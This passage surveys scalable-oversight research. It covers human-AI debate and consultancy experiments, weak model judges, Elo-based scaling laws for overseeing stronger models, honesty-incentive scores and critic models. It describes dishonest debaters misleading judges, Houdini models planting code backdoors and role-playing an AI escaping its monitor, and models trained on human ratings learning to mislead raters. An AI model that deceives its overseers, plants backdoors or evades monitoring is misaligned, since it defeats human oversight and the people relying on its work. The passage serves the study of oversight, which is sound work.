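People working with the assistant did better than people or the assistant did alone. They asked it for facts and definitions before asking for the answer, to avoid being persuaded of a wrong answer early on. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation in between, which revealed inconsistencies in its answers. For the stories, they asked for a supporting quotation and looked for it in the text.

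The experiment was easier than real oversight in one important way, because Bowman and colleagues told participants the correct answer after each question. They also excluded the best participant in each group, who had scored 84 and 89 per cent without help, because the test requires judges who lack the relevant skill or knowledge. Participants were also overconfident. When their combined vote on exam questions indicated 99 per cent confidence, it was right only 81 per cent of the time.

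Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the conversations and found a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. People who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly than those who asked once or not at all. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the assistant with the rest. That works as long as people know things the assistant doesn't, so the advantage will shrink as models learn more. This explanation is uncertain because people presumably talk longer about harder questions, and Recchia and colleagues say it doesn't account for the results on the stories.

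They then ran their own experiment with questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. The 192 participants knew little about these subjects and were right 55 per cent of the time on their own. Each answered four questions, and the AI model's first answer was correct on exactly three of them. After talking to the model, participants were right 71 per cent of the time, compared with the 75 per cent they would have reached by always accepting its first answer.

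Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which is a little like a one-round debate. They scored 73 per cent, against 69 per cent for the others, and Recchia and colleagues found no significant overall benefit. But when the model's first answer was wrong, which is when an overseer most needs help, people who had read both arguments did clearly better. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

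In 72 cases, a participant gave the right answer even though the model's first answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant had got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from several of its replies, or both. Participants would find fewer contradictions in a model that lies consistently or is consistently mistaken.

A second experiment, by Recchia and colleagues, gave people more time. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The participants first saw an AI model's answer and its reasons, and knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. Participants with the list were right 73 per cent of the time, those without it 74 per cent, and the model 75 per cent. Ten other people who did the research without seeing any AI answer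 were also right 73 per cent of the time. Two of them beat all 106 people in the main experiment, though with only ten people that could easily be luck.

More worryingly, participants became more confident in the model's answer after doing their research, even when that answer was wrong. This also happened in the second half of the study, when they received an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people who confirmed some true detail in the model's argument became more confident in its conclusion. A judge who has already seen a capable model's answer may therefore do badly even with time, a financial incentive and a search engine.

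These results are less surprising given a review, cited by Recchia and colleagues, in which Vaccaro and colleagues examined more than a hundred experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, adding people usually made the result worse.

### Short debates about texts the judge could read

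Two experiments in 2022 came closer to debate and found no benefit. The first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), used the same kind of stories as Bowman and colleagues. The researchers hired 14 experienced writers to argue for one of two answers in at most 500 characters, with up to three quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer, whether it was right or wrong. The 194 judges, recruited online, had 90 seconds to look at the story and any other material they received.

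Judges who saw only the story did worst. Those who also saw the quotations did best, and adding the arguments didn't help. About a quarter of the judges who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments, although these judges were no more or less accurate than the rest.

Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments might have failed because neither writer had replied to the other. They tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). New writers wrote counter-arguments to the existing arguments, and 16 judges, the better half of a trial group, had up to five minutes to answer each question or decline to answer. With the arguments and counter-arguments, judges were right 72 per cent of the time and wrong 21 per cent. With only the story and the quotations, they were right 75 per cent of the time and wrong 17 or 18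 per cent. When the experimenters increased the penalty for wrong answers, judges in both conditions declined more often, and the small disadvantage of the arguments almost disappeared. None of the differences between the two conditions was statistically significant.

Neither experiment gave debate a good chance to work. The first had no replies and the second had one, so the writers could not narrow the dispute to a point that the judge could settle. The judges could also look at the story, and time spent on the arguments left them less time to read it. In that situation, a good quotation is much more useful than an argument that one side has written to mislead, because the quotation shows the judge where to look.

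### Debates about texts the judge could not see

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debate did better once Michael, Mahdi and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge could not read. They recruited human debaters, some from New York University's debate team, and also tried AI debaters. They compared debate with consultancy, where a single expert argues for one answer and the judge questions them. The consultant defended the correct answer only half the time.

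Judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and needed less information to reach a verdict. Human debaters were more skilled than the AI debaters, and using them made judges more accurate with debate but less accurate with consultancy. Zhang and colleagues report that many of the judges' mistakes in consultancy happened because the consultant withheld the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage.

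*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) extended this design to stronger AI debaters, with both people and weaker AI models as judges. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the human judges benefited substantially. The weaker models benefited too. They had a lot to gain because they could not have known the correct answer without the text, and so started near chance.

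Debate works better when the text is hidden from the judge, partly because the judge starts with almost no evidence, so nearly anything accurate is useful. A quotation is also much harder to fake than an argument, provided somebody checks it against the text, so an honest debater with the right passage can often win just by showing it to the judge.

The results also depend on the comparison condition. Judges in the experiments by Parrish and colleagues started from a strong position because they already had good quotations and part of the text. In consultancy, the adviser is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50 per cent. Recchia and colleagues point out that overseers of real AI systems will more often face a model that is usually right. In 2025 they knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight procedure had beaten judges who were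 simply given a modern frontier model's argument for its own answer. Consultancy with assigned answers is still a reasonable model of what could go wrong in training, where a system may learn to defend whatever answer the rater will accept, but it is a poor guide to how much debate would improve on the advice of a mostly honest assistant.

Hiding a text also imitates only one reason people fail to check an output. A judge with the story and half an hour could read it and answer the question, so we can learn something from these experiments about outputs that are too long to read, but less about those that are too technical. Barnes and colleagues tried hidden texts in 2019 but chose physics instead, partly because they wanted the judge to struggle with unfamiliar concepts. A lay judge can understand a sentence from a science fiction story, but a quotation from a physics textbook may not help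 her.

### Contested claims and prior beliefs

Judges in the experiments with stories had no reason to care which answer was right. But people often have opinions before a debate starts, and more recent experiments test whether debate can change mistaken ones.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked people to judge true and false claims about COVID-19 after either a debate between AI systems or a consultancy. The AI systems could refer to scientific evidence, but the judges could not read the articles. Rahman and colleagues separated judges with mainstream views from sceptical ones. Judges became more accurate after debate, although Carro and colleagues report that the gains were smaller than in their own study.

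Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people online and divided them between five versions of the experiment. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Someone who thinks that no such aircraft ever flew will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, not with an existing market. About half of the judges in each version began with a wrong general belief of this kind. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the consultant and both debaters, who had three turns of up to 100 words each.

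Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate. After a consultancy, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change well within the range of chance, although the judges became more confident. In a further version, Carro and colleagues asked about a different statement on the same subject after the debate, and 58.4 per cent chose correctly. This was not significantly better than guessing, so it does not show that people had revised their general belief.

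The main result is statistically significant but not very strong. The percentages match 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it, and 53 isn't clearly better than chance. This group also happened to start lower than the others, so its score might have risen a little if the judges had simply thought again. A larger group, who read the debates before discussing them with each other, went from 52 to 63 per cent. Its final score is clearly better than chance, but the increase was no longer significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran. Together, the two groups' results suggest that debate helped, perhaps by 10 to 15 percentage points.

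Discussing the question with other judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63 per cent before the discussion and 62 per cent after it. Another group discussed the question with two AI models, each of which defended one of the statements, and improved only from 54 to 57 per cent. Combining the judges' separate verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues did this, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 46 per cent before the debates to 65 per cent after them. Individual judges who were at least 85 per cent confident after a debate were right 75 per cent of the time, but they made up only about a quarter of the total. A developer could keep only their verdicts, but each one would cost roughly four times as much.

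These debaters had no hidden text, but they knew many facts that the judges didn't. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies missing information, and that explanation fits the earlier results better than a rule about hidden texts would. One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no specialist in the subjects checked them. The questions were also about facts and needed little reasoning, so the study provides little evidence about long arguments.

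The studies that presented both sides to human judges used quite different comparisons:

| Study | What the judge lacked | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Single-Turn Debate*, by Parrish and colleagues | Time to read the story | Story and quotations without arguments | No gain |
| *Two-Turn Debate*, by Parrish and colleagues | Time to read the story | Story and quotations without arguments | 72% with arguments, 75% without |
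| Michael and colleagues | Any access to the text | Consultant who was wrong half the time | Debate more accurate |
| Khan and colleagues | Any access to the text | Consultancy | Debate more accurate |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Specialist knowledge | Conversation with the model, without arguments for both answers | 73% against 69%; a clear gain only when the model was wrong |
| Rahman and colleagues | The scientific articles | Consultancy | Some gain from debate |
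| Carro and colleagues | Specialist knowledge | The judge's own earlier answer | 41% before debate, 58% after |

In the two largest recent experiments, no accuracy measured after a debate came near 90 per cent, but this doesn't show that debate can't reach it. The online judges read a few hundred words and decided quickly, while Barnes and colleagues wanted careful judges and rules that force each dispute to narrow. Those rules have hardly featured in the later experiments, most of which use a few short, free-form speeches. The OpenAI team abandoned roughly this format because the dishonest debater could evade every question.

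### More persuasive debaters

AI systems that argue better can mislead a judge who hears only one of them. Recchia and colleagues describe this effect in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, where judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. But when judges heard two debaters, their accuracy rose as Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive arguments on both sides. Michael and colleagues had found the same when they compared human debaters with AI ones.

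The likely reason is that skill helped the honest side more. A better debater finds the passage that settles the question, and that passage supports the honest side. If so, a judge could be safer hearing two very persuasive systems than two mediocre ones, and much safer than hearing a single persuasive adviser. This requires evidence that the honest debater can show and the judge can understand. In a debate about an unfamiliar branch of physics, extra skill might mostly help the dishonest side sound reasonable.

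Debate also depends on the two sides being about equally skilled. Even copies of one model may not be equally good at defending true and false answers. Carro and colleagues had to instruct their debaters to keep to a consistent position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise converge on the same one. If the debater defending the false answer argues weakly, debate looks more reliable than it is.

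The debaters in that study also had no training against human judges. They defended statements the researchers had chosen, and didn't know the judge's prior beliefs. Carro and colleagues accept that their results therefore describe average cases, not the worst ones. A system trained on many thousands of human verdicts could learn which false claims people tend to accept, and if it were free to choose its own answer, it could choose one of those.

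## Experiments with models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a weaker AI model as the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) generated about 5 million model outputs for *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. That let them try several judges on nine tasks and change the rules one at a time, which would be unaffordable with people.

A model judge also lets researchers set the gap in capability between judge and debaters. Models come in many sizes, so the same debates can go to a weak judge, a middling one and one as capable as the debaters. Researchers don't have to hide a text from the judge to put it at a disadvantage, although many still do.

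A model may not judge as a person would. It learned from much of the same text as the debaters, so it may share their mistakes, and its developers trained it mostly to answer questions, not to judge arguments. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used a model judge and warns that it is probably a poor substitute for people on subjective questions, where the judge's prior beliefs matter a great deal.

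Evidence on how closely models match people is mixed. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), some models agreed with human raters of debate speeches about as well as the raters agreed with each other. But strong models tended to give lower scores than people, and on one measure two small models matched people better than the much stronger GPT-4o. Even close agreement about which speeches are good wouldn't show that the same tricks fool models and people. When Carro and colleagues tested both in the same study, debate helped the people but had mixed effects on the models.

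Experiments with model judges are therefore weak evidence about how well people would judge. They are better evidence about how well models can supervise other models, an approach developers will probably rely on anyway.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The first experiment of this kind, which Irving and colleagues reported in 2018 alongside their theorem, used no language. Two debaters see a picture of a handwritten digit, which the judge can't see. One names the correct digit and the other names a wrong one. They then take turns showing the judge one inked pixel at a time, up to a total of six. The judge is a small image classifier trained to recognise digits from six randomly chosen inked pixels, and it picks whichever of the two digits it gives the higher probability.

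The classifier named the correct digit 59.4 per cent of the time from six random pixels, but when the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9 per cent of the pictures. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent. The test was fairly strict, because the honest debater won on a picture only if it could beat all nine possible lies. The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge freely, so they came close to the perfect play that the theorem assumes.

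The rule that a debater must state its claim in advance was crucial. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit beforehand and could win with any wrong one, the honest side won only 74.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four.

Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suggest that this happened because the debaters could reveal only inked pixels. The best evidence that a 5 is not an 8 is a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, and the honest debater could not show it under the rules. A procedure can therefore fail even with perfect debaters and a competent judge if nobody can present the decisive evidence.

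Irving and colleagues describe the experiment as replacing a debater who thinks better than the judge with one who knows more. Neither debater could misreport a pixel, so the judge never had to evaluate an argument. The experiment also compared debate only with showing the judge random pixels. A single honest helper might have done as well as two opposed debaters, though a single dishonest one could presumably have badly misled the judge.

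### Nine tasks and four judges

Language models made it possible to test real arguments. Khan and colleagues had found that debate helped model judges that couldn't see a story. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether debate would also help when no text was hidden from the judge.

The experimenters took 128 questions from each of nine sets and reduced each question to two possible answers. In three of the sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, and a program checked that their quotations were genuine. Five sets had no hidden information and covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, school mathematics, formal logic and graduate-level science. The ninth combined text with images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played both the debaters and the consultant. The debates lasted three rounds, and the experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer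 half the time. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5.

Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks, which Kenton and colleagues regard as encouraging but not very demanding. The more important comparison is with a judge who simply answers the question alone:

| Judge | Debate compared with judging alone, article hidden | Debate compared with judging alone, nothing hidden |
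|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

When the judges could not see the article, debate helped all but the weakest. But they all did better still when they could read the article, so debate only partly made up for not seeing it.

Without hidden information, the results are disappointing. The top and bottom rows are perhaps the least relevant, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging debaters as capable as itself. The middle two rows are closest to the situation scalable oversight is meant for, and they show a small benefit or none. The benefit for GPT-3.5 was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but this is weak evidence because it was one of many comparisons.

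Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round of debate and three, although the theory suggests that debate should help more when the debaters have several rounds to narrow the dispute. Letting each debater write four arguments and submit the most persuasive one didn't noticeably help either, and asking the judge to reason step by step either made no difference or made the judge less accurate. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found, and it was hard to see on questions without a hidden article.

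They also read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had picked the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge made a logical error. Often the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge still ruled for the other side. This is worrying because logic puzzles have short steps and no vague terms, so they ought to be a good subject for debate.

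The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions. In half of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had found a reading that supported its answer. Barnes and colleagues had run into the same problem with their physics puzzles.

### When the model chooses its own answer

Kenton and colleagues also tested a consultant that defends the answer it would choose itself. This resembles real use more closely, because the model is usually right. Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the correct answer to 88 per cent of the questions with articles, 84 per cent of those with text alone and 71 per cent of those with images. The researchers compared this consultant with a debate in which one debater defends the model's own choice and an opponent argues against it.

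Judges tended to believe the consultant whether it was right or wrong. In the debates, they were somewhat less accurate than with the consultant when the model's choice was right, but much more accurate when it was wrong.

For example, if a model answers 84 out of 100 questions correctly, a judge who always believes it gives 84 correct verdicts and misses all 16 mistakes. A judge who hears an opponent might uphold 90 per cent of the correct answers and reject 40 per cent of the wrong ones, giving about 82 correct verdicts. The first judge is better for someone who only wants answers, but the second is probably better for training the model, because the first rewards every mistake as if it were correct.

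Overall accuracy can be a misleading way to compare procedures. Kenton and colleagues found that judges who heard a consultant free to choose which answer to defend were more accurate overall on the questions with articles, but worse at noticing the consultant's errors.

Results might improve in future, because nobody had trained these models for their roles. Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training favours answering a question directly over judging a debate, and that some practice at judging would help. But the models had also been trained to be honest, which may have made the dishonest debaters less effective than they could have been.

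### How large the gap should be

Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not by too much. Later experiments mostly fit this pattern. When Carro and colleagues had models judge their debates on little-known scientific subjects, debate significantly helped only one of the unmodified judges, GPT-5.2. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate, possibly because that model was too close in ability to the debaters. It also made several open-source models less accurate, and these may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments.

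These model judges still reached higher final accuracy than the human judges, probably because they already knew more about the subjects. A judge who starts with more knowledge has less to learn from a debate, so a developer could easily find that debate doesn't help a model judge and wrongly conclude that it wouldn't help people either. Carro and colleagues also tried panels of model judges. Most ways of combining them brought no significant improvement, and using seven judges instead of three added cost without a reliable benefit.

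Debate seems to protect weak judges against a misleading adviser. In the tests with models in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges improved when a single consultant argued for the truth and became much less accurate when it argued for a falsehood. Their accuracy was steadier with two debaters, although GPT-4o's judgments depended partly on whether the honest debater spoke first. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate's advantage was smaller with a more capable judge, which did considerably better under consultancy and about the same under debate.

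### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Each of these experiments compares a few judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to describe how the chance of successful oversight changes as the capability gap widens between the overseer and the model it oversees. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch bad behaviour, and a usually more capable Houdini, which tries to get away with it.

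They measure ability with Elo ratings, which chess players use. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. If the Guard has a rating of G and the Houdini a rating of H, the Guard's chance of winning is

*1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).*

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A Guard rated 200 points below its opponent wins about 24 per cent of games, and one rated 400 points below wins about 9 per cent. Only the difference between ratings matters, so a rating of 1,200 can be interpreted only by comparing it with another rating.

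Each model has three ratings. Its general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The other two come from playing a given game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. Engels and colleagues expect a model's rating in a game to stay flat while the model is too weak to play, rise in a straight line as it becomes more capable, and flatten again once it plays perfectly. They confirmed this shape with a simple counting game, then had models play four games that resemble oversight.

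In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify the player who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, the Guard is the judge, and the Houdini argues both sides of a question over three rounds. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a program so that it passes its tests but gives a wrong output for one chosen input, and the Guard inspects the code. In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays the system that monitors it. A third model narrates the events and decides whether the escape succeeded.

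| Game | How game ratings change with general ability | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both rise, the Guard's faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | The Guard's rises, the Houdini's stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both rise, the Houdini's faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The Guard's rises, the Houdini's stays mostly flat | 9.4% |

The estimate of 51.7 per cent for Debate means that the judge's verdict would be nearly worthless at this gap, since a judge who tossed a coin would succeed 50 per cent of the time. Debate's much higher success rate is not directly comparable with those of the other games, where a Guard that acts at random almost never wins.

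The results in the middle column are more favourable to debate. On three of the four sets of questions, a more capable judge did better, while more capable debaters didn't mislead it more often, presumably because the honest side improved as well. On the fourth, making the judge or the debaters more capable made little difference. But Engels and colleagues used only 20 questions from each set, so they could easily have missed small effects.

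Backdoor Code has the opposite pattern, though the details make this less alarming for anyone relying on models to review code. More capable Houdinis produced working backdoors more often, but the Guards caught those backdoors just as easily as the ones from weaker Houdinis. Even the strongest Houdinis won only about half their games against the weakest Guards.

The percentages in the last column deserve little weight. The 14 models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. The figures for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond any match that took place. The general rating is also imperfect for this purpose, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge, because it reflects what people like as well as what models can do. And we can learn only a little about a model that is trying to escape by instructing one to play at escaping.

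### Chains of overseers

If a Guard can't oversee a much more capable Houdini directly, it might oversee a slightly more capable one, which could then serve as the Guard for the next Houdini. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. The percentages in the table are already based on the best number of steps for each game.

More steps make each game easier for the Guard, but every step has to succeed. Suppose that a Guard beats an equally capable Houdini 91 per cent of the time, and that each point of general rating adds one point to both game ratings. The Guard would win only 9 per cent of the time against a Houdini whose general rating is 800 points higher. With two steps of 400 points, each game is even, so the chain succeeds 25 per cent of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76 per cent of the time and the chain succeeds 33 per cent of the time.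 Eight steps would reduce this to 27 per cent, because the extra chances of failure outweigh the easier games.

Chains help most when the game favours the Guard. In the extreme case, where the game is very hard for Houdinis, the best number of steps is about one for every 174 points of general rating. When an equally capable Houdini has the advantage, a single step appears to be best, since any chain would start with a game the Guard is likely to lose. Engels and colleagues therefore advise looking for forms of oversight that favour the Guard at equal ability, and in which greater ability helps the Guard more than the Houdini.

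The calculation assumes that failures at different steps are independent and that a Guard's victory produces a model that can be trusted as the next Guard. The second assumption is strong, because judging one debate correctly doesn't make the debaters trustworthy. If a subtle flaw survived the first step, every later overseer might inherit it, and the chain would be less reliable than the product of its steps' success rates.

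Engels and colleagues contrast their results with the standards for other dangerous technologies, such as the American requirement that a nuclear reactor's risk of core damage be below 1 in 10,000 per year. They suggest that their calculation, using more realistic games, could eventually estimate the probability of losing control of a powerful AI system. With the present games, it is more useful for comparing ways of arranging a chain than for predicting whether a chain would work.

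### How much a procedure rewards honesty

Judge accuracy may be the wrong thing to measure. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) show this in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* with a procedure in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90 per cent of the time. A judge who believed everything would therefore score over 90 per cent without overseeing anything, and would outscore many judges in debate experiments.

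Earlier researchers mostly avoided this by comparing debate with consultancy, in which the judge has one adviser. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that this comparison gives no way to rank debate against other procedures, because the judge's accuracy under consultancy depends on how often the experimenter assumes the adviser will lie. Letting the adviser choose whether to lie doesn't solve the problem, because the result then depends on how honest current models are, and future models may not be as honest.

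Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much better off a model is if it tells the truth. The experimenter runs the procedure twice, once with the model defending the true answer and once with it defending the false one. Each time, the judge gives a probability that the model's answer is correct. The score is

*log(probability when the model defends the truth) − log(probability when it defends the falsehood).*

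If the judge gives an honest model a probability of 0.8 and a dishonest one 0.6, the score is about 0.29. A more sceptical judge that gives them 0.7 and 0.2 scores about 1.25, despite the honest model's lower probability, because models have much less incentive to lie. A judge that accepts everything gives both a probability of 1 and scores zero.

When both debaters are the same model and speak at the same time, the two runs produce the same transcript, so this score effectively measures the judge's accuracy. Earlier findings about debate itself are therefore still usable, but the comparison with consultancy needs replacing.

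Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the score on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Some of the models making the arguments had a calculator and the judge did not. In practice they used a variant of the score without logarithms, whose highest possible value is 2:

| Procedure | Advantage of honesty |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone, with the model rewarded for agreeing | 1.24 |
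| One argument for one side, without questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Consultancy did much worse than giving the judge no help. The judge could question the consultant, which seems to have given a dishonest consultant more chances to mislead it. That would help explain why debate so regularly beats consultancy. But debate's lead over a judge with no help is modest, much as in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, and the number of turns again made no difference. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that school mathematics may be too simple for extra turns to matter.

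They describe the experiment as a demonstration, with one judge model and one kind of question. Like the other studies here, it relies on models that lie when told to, and a model that had learned to deceive in training might lie better. The score is also an average, so where a single undetected lie could be catastrophic, they recommend looking at the cases in which honesty had the smallest advantage.

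### Specialists who can only rule answers out

All of these procedures end with one judge who must decide which answer is right. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers questions that span too many fields for any one expert to do this. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. Yin and colleagues show how to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial judgements, which they call complementary labels.

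Each question has a fixed number of possible answers, K, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. For every question, the experimenter picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer is the one in their field. If the specialist says yes, the experimenter has the correct answer. If the specialist says no, the experimenter knows only that one option is wrong, and checks whether the model chose it. If q is the share of these questions on which the model avoided the option that the specialist ruled out, its estimated accuracy is

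*A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).*

Suppose each of 300 questions has four possible answers, specialists have ruled out one on each, and the model chose the ruled-out answer 20 times. Then q is 280/300, or about 0.933, and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.933 − 2, or 80 per cent. Each question has three wrong answers, so when the model is wrong, there is a one in three chance that it chose the one the specialists ruled out. The 20 detected errors therefore suggest about 60 errors in total, which is 20 per cent of 300.

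Each complementary label gives less information than a correct answer, so an estimate needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many of them to be equally precise. With four options (K = 4) and 80 per cent accuracy (A = 0.8), that is 3.5 times as many, so the 300 labels in the example are worth about 86 correct answers. With 16 options and 20 per cent accuracy, it is 71 times as many.

Yin and colleagues tested the formula on standard sets of exam questions in medicine, science, mathematics and general knowledge. With enough complementary labels to match the precision of a smaller set of correct answers, the estimates differed by about 2 to 4 percentage points from the accuracy measured with all the correct answers. Combining complementary labels with correct answers brought the estimate within a point of that accuracy on four of the five tests. On the fifth, a small set of very hard science questions,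 the estimate was still more than 5 points too high.

The method was weakest in a test on Japanese financial reports, where the model had to identify a company's industry from 16 possibilities. With 496 reports, the complementary labels gave an estimated accuracy of 11 per cent with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so the estimate was almost uninformative. Using 3,269 reports reduced the standard deviation to about 6 points.

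The labels can also guide the design of an AI system. Yin and colleagues gave the estimated accuracy to two programs that automatically search for good ways to combine several model calls. The resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones on graduate-level science, mathematics and classifying medical abstracts. For each system they tried two versions of the score and reported whichever worked better, so the improvement may be slightly exaggerated.

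No specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers generated the labels from known answers, so every "no" was correct. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. In the example with four options, if specialists wrongly reject a correct answer in their own field 5 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the estimate falls from 80 to about 76 per cent. Fields can also overlap, as when a patient has two diseases.

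Unlike debate, the method estimates how often a model is right across many questions, which would help a developer choose between two models. But the model's answer to a particular question may still be wrong after a specialist rules out some other option. The method also needs a list of possible answers with a specialist for each, so it can't be applied directly to a long proof or a report. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended work could take this form. When a large computer system fails, for instance, the engineers responsible for each component can say whether the fault is in theirs, even if none understands the whole system.

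## Experiments that train models on the verdicts

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers gave a judge a fixed set of outputs and counted the correct verdicts. Training on the verdicts is a harder test, because the model can learn to produce the outputs that fool the judge, however rare they were at first. Suppose a judge assesses every answer correctly except those that falsely claim the question contains a mistake. If one ordinary answer in 1,000 does this, she is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but a model that happens to make this claim during training may soon make it in most of its answers.

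The theorems about debate don't establish whether this will happen, because they assume both debaters play as well as possible. Training only makes a model slightly more likely to repeat whatever recently earned a reward, and the model can settle on a strategy that is merely good enough against the current opponent and judge. Researchers have to run the training to find out which strategy the model learns.

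### What models learned from human ratings

An early experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), seemed to show the problem with human judges. They trained models in the usual way, on a reward signal that stands in for human ratings. The models answered questions about long stories and wrote programs, and people had three to ten minutes to decide whether each output was correct. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong outputs rose by 24.1 per cent for the stories and 18.3 per cent for the programs.

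For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models on a perfect reward signal, given only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. The outputs became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. The reward didn't encourage the models to explain their answers to the story questions well, so people often marked those answers "unsure". Even a perfect reward signal may therefore produce work that people can't check.

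These results now look less secure. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and the reward unusually easy to exploit. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that training on human ratings gives a model some incentive to mislead, but the size of the effect measured in 2024 is probably a poor guide to its size elsewhere.

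### Critics and planted flaws

One possible remedy is to give the judge a second model that looks for flaws. Saunders and colleagues had models criticise summaries in 2022, and McAleese and colleagues had them criticise code in 2024. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recounts that the critiques helped people find flaws, but that critics can also report problems that don't exist. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but also wrote outputs that were harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious whether judging gets easier or harder as models improve.

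Jan Leike, who worked on both projects, describes a way to measure this in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* and credits the idea to William Saunders. The experimenter takes a model's answer to a real request and makes a second version with a subtle flaw. Each participant sees one version, chosen at random, and has to say whether it contains the flaw. Some participants work alone and others have an AI assistant. The experimenter knows which version is worse without knowing how good the original was, so the test also works on tasks that no expert could grade.

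False alarms show up only on the originals. Suppose people working alone reject 30 of 100 flawed answers and 10 of 100 originals. If a critic raises those numbers to 60 and 40, people catch twice as many flaws, but mainly because they have become more likely to reject any answer.

In the 2022 research, people with critiques found more flaws in summaries written by a model, summaries written by people and summaries in which a person had deliberately inserted a flaw. Leike called the effect fairly subtle, and acknowledged that people tend to insert flaws that aren't hard to find. A member of his audience pointed out that if a model inserts the flaws instead, its edits may leave traces unrelated to the flaw, and an AI assistant might recognise those rather than the flaw itself. Leike agreed that removing such traces could be difficult.

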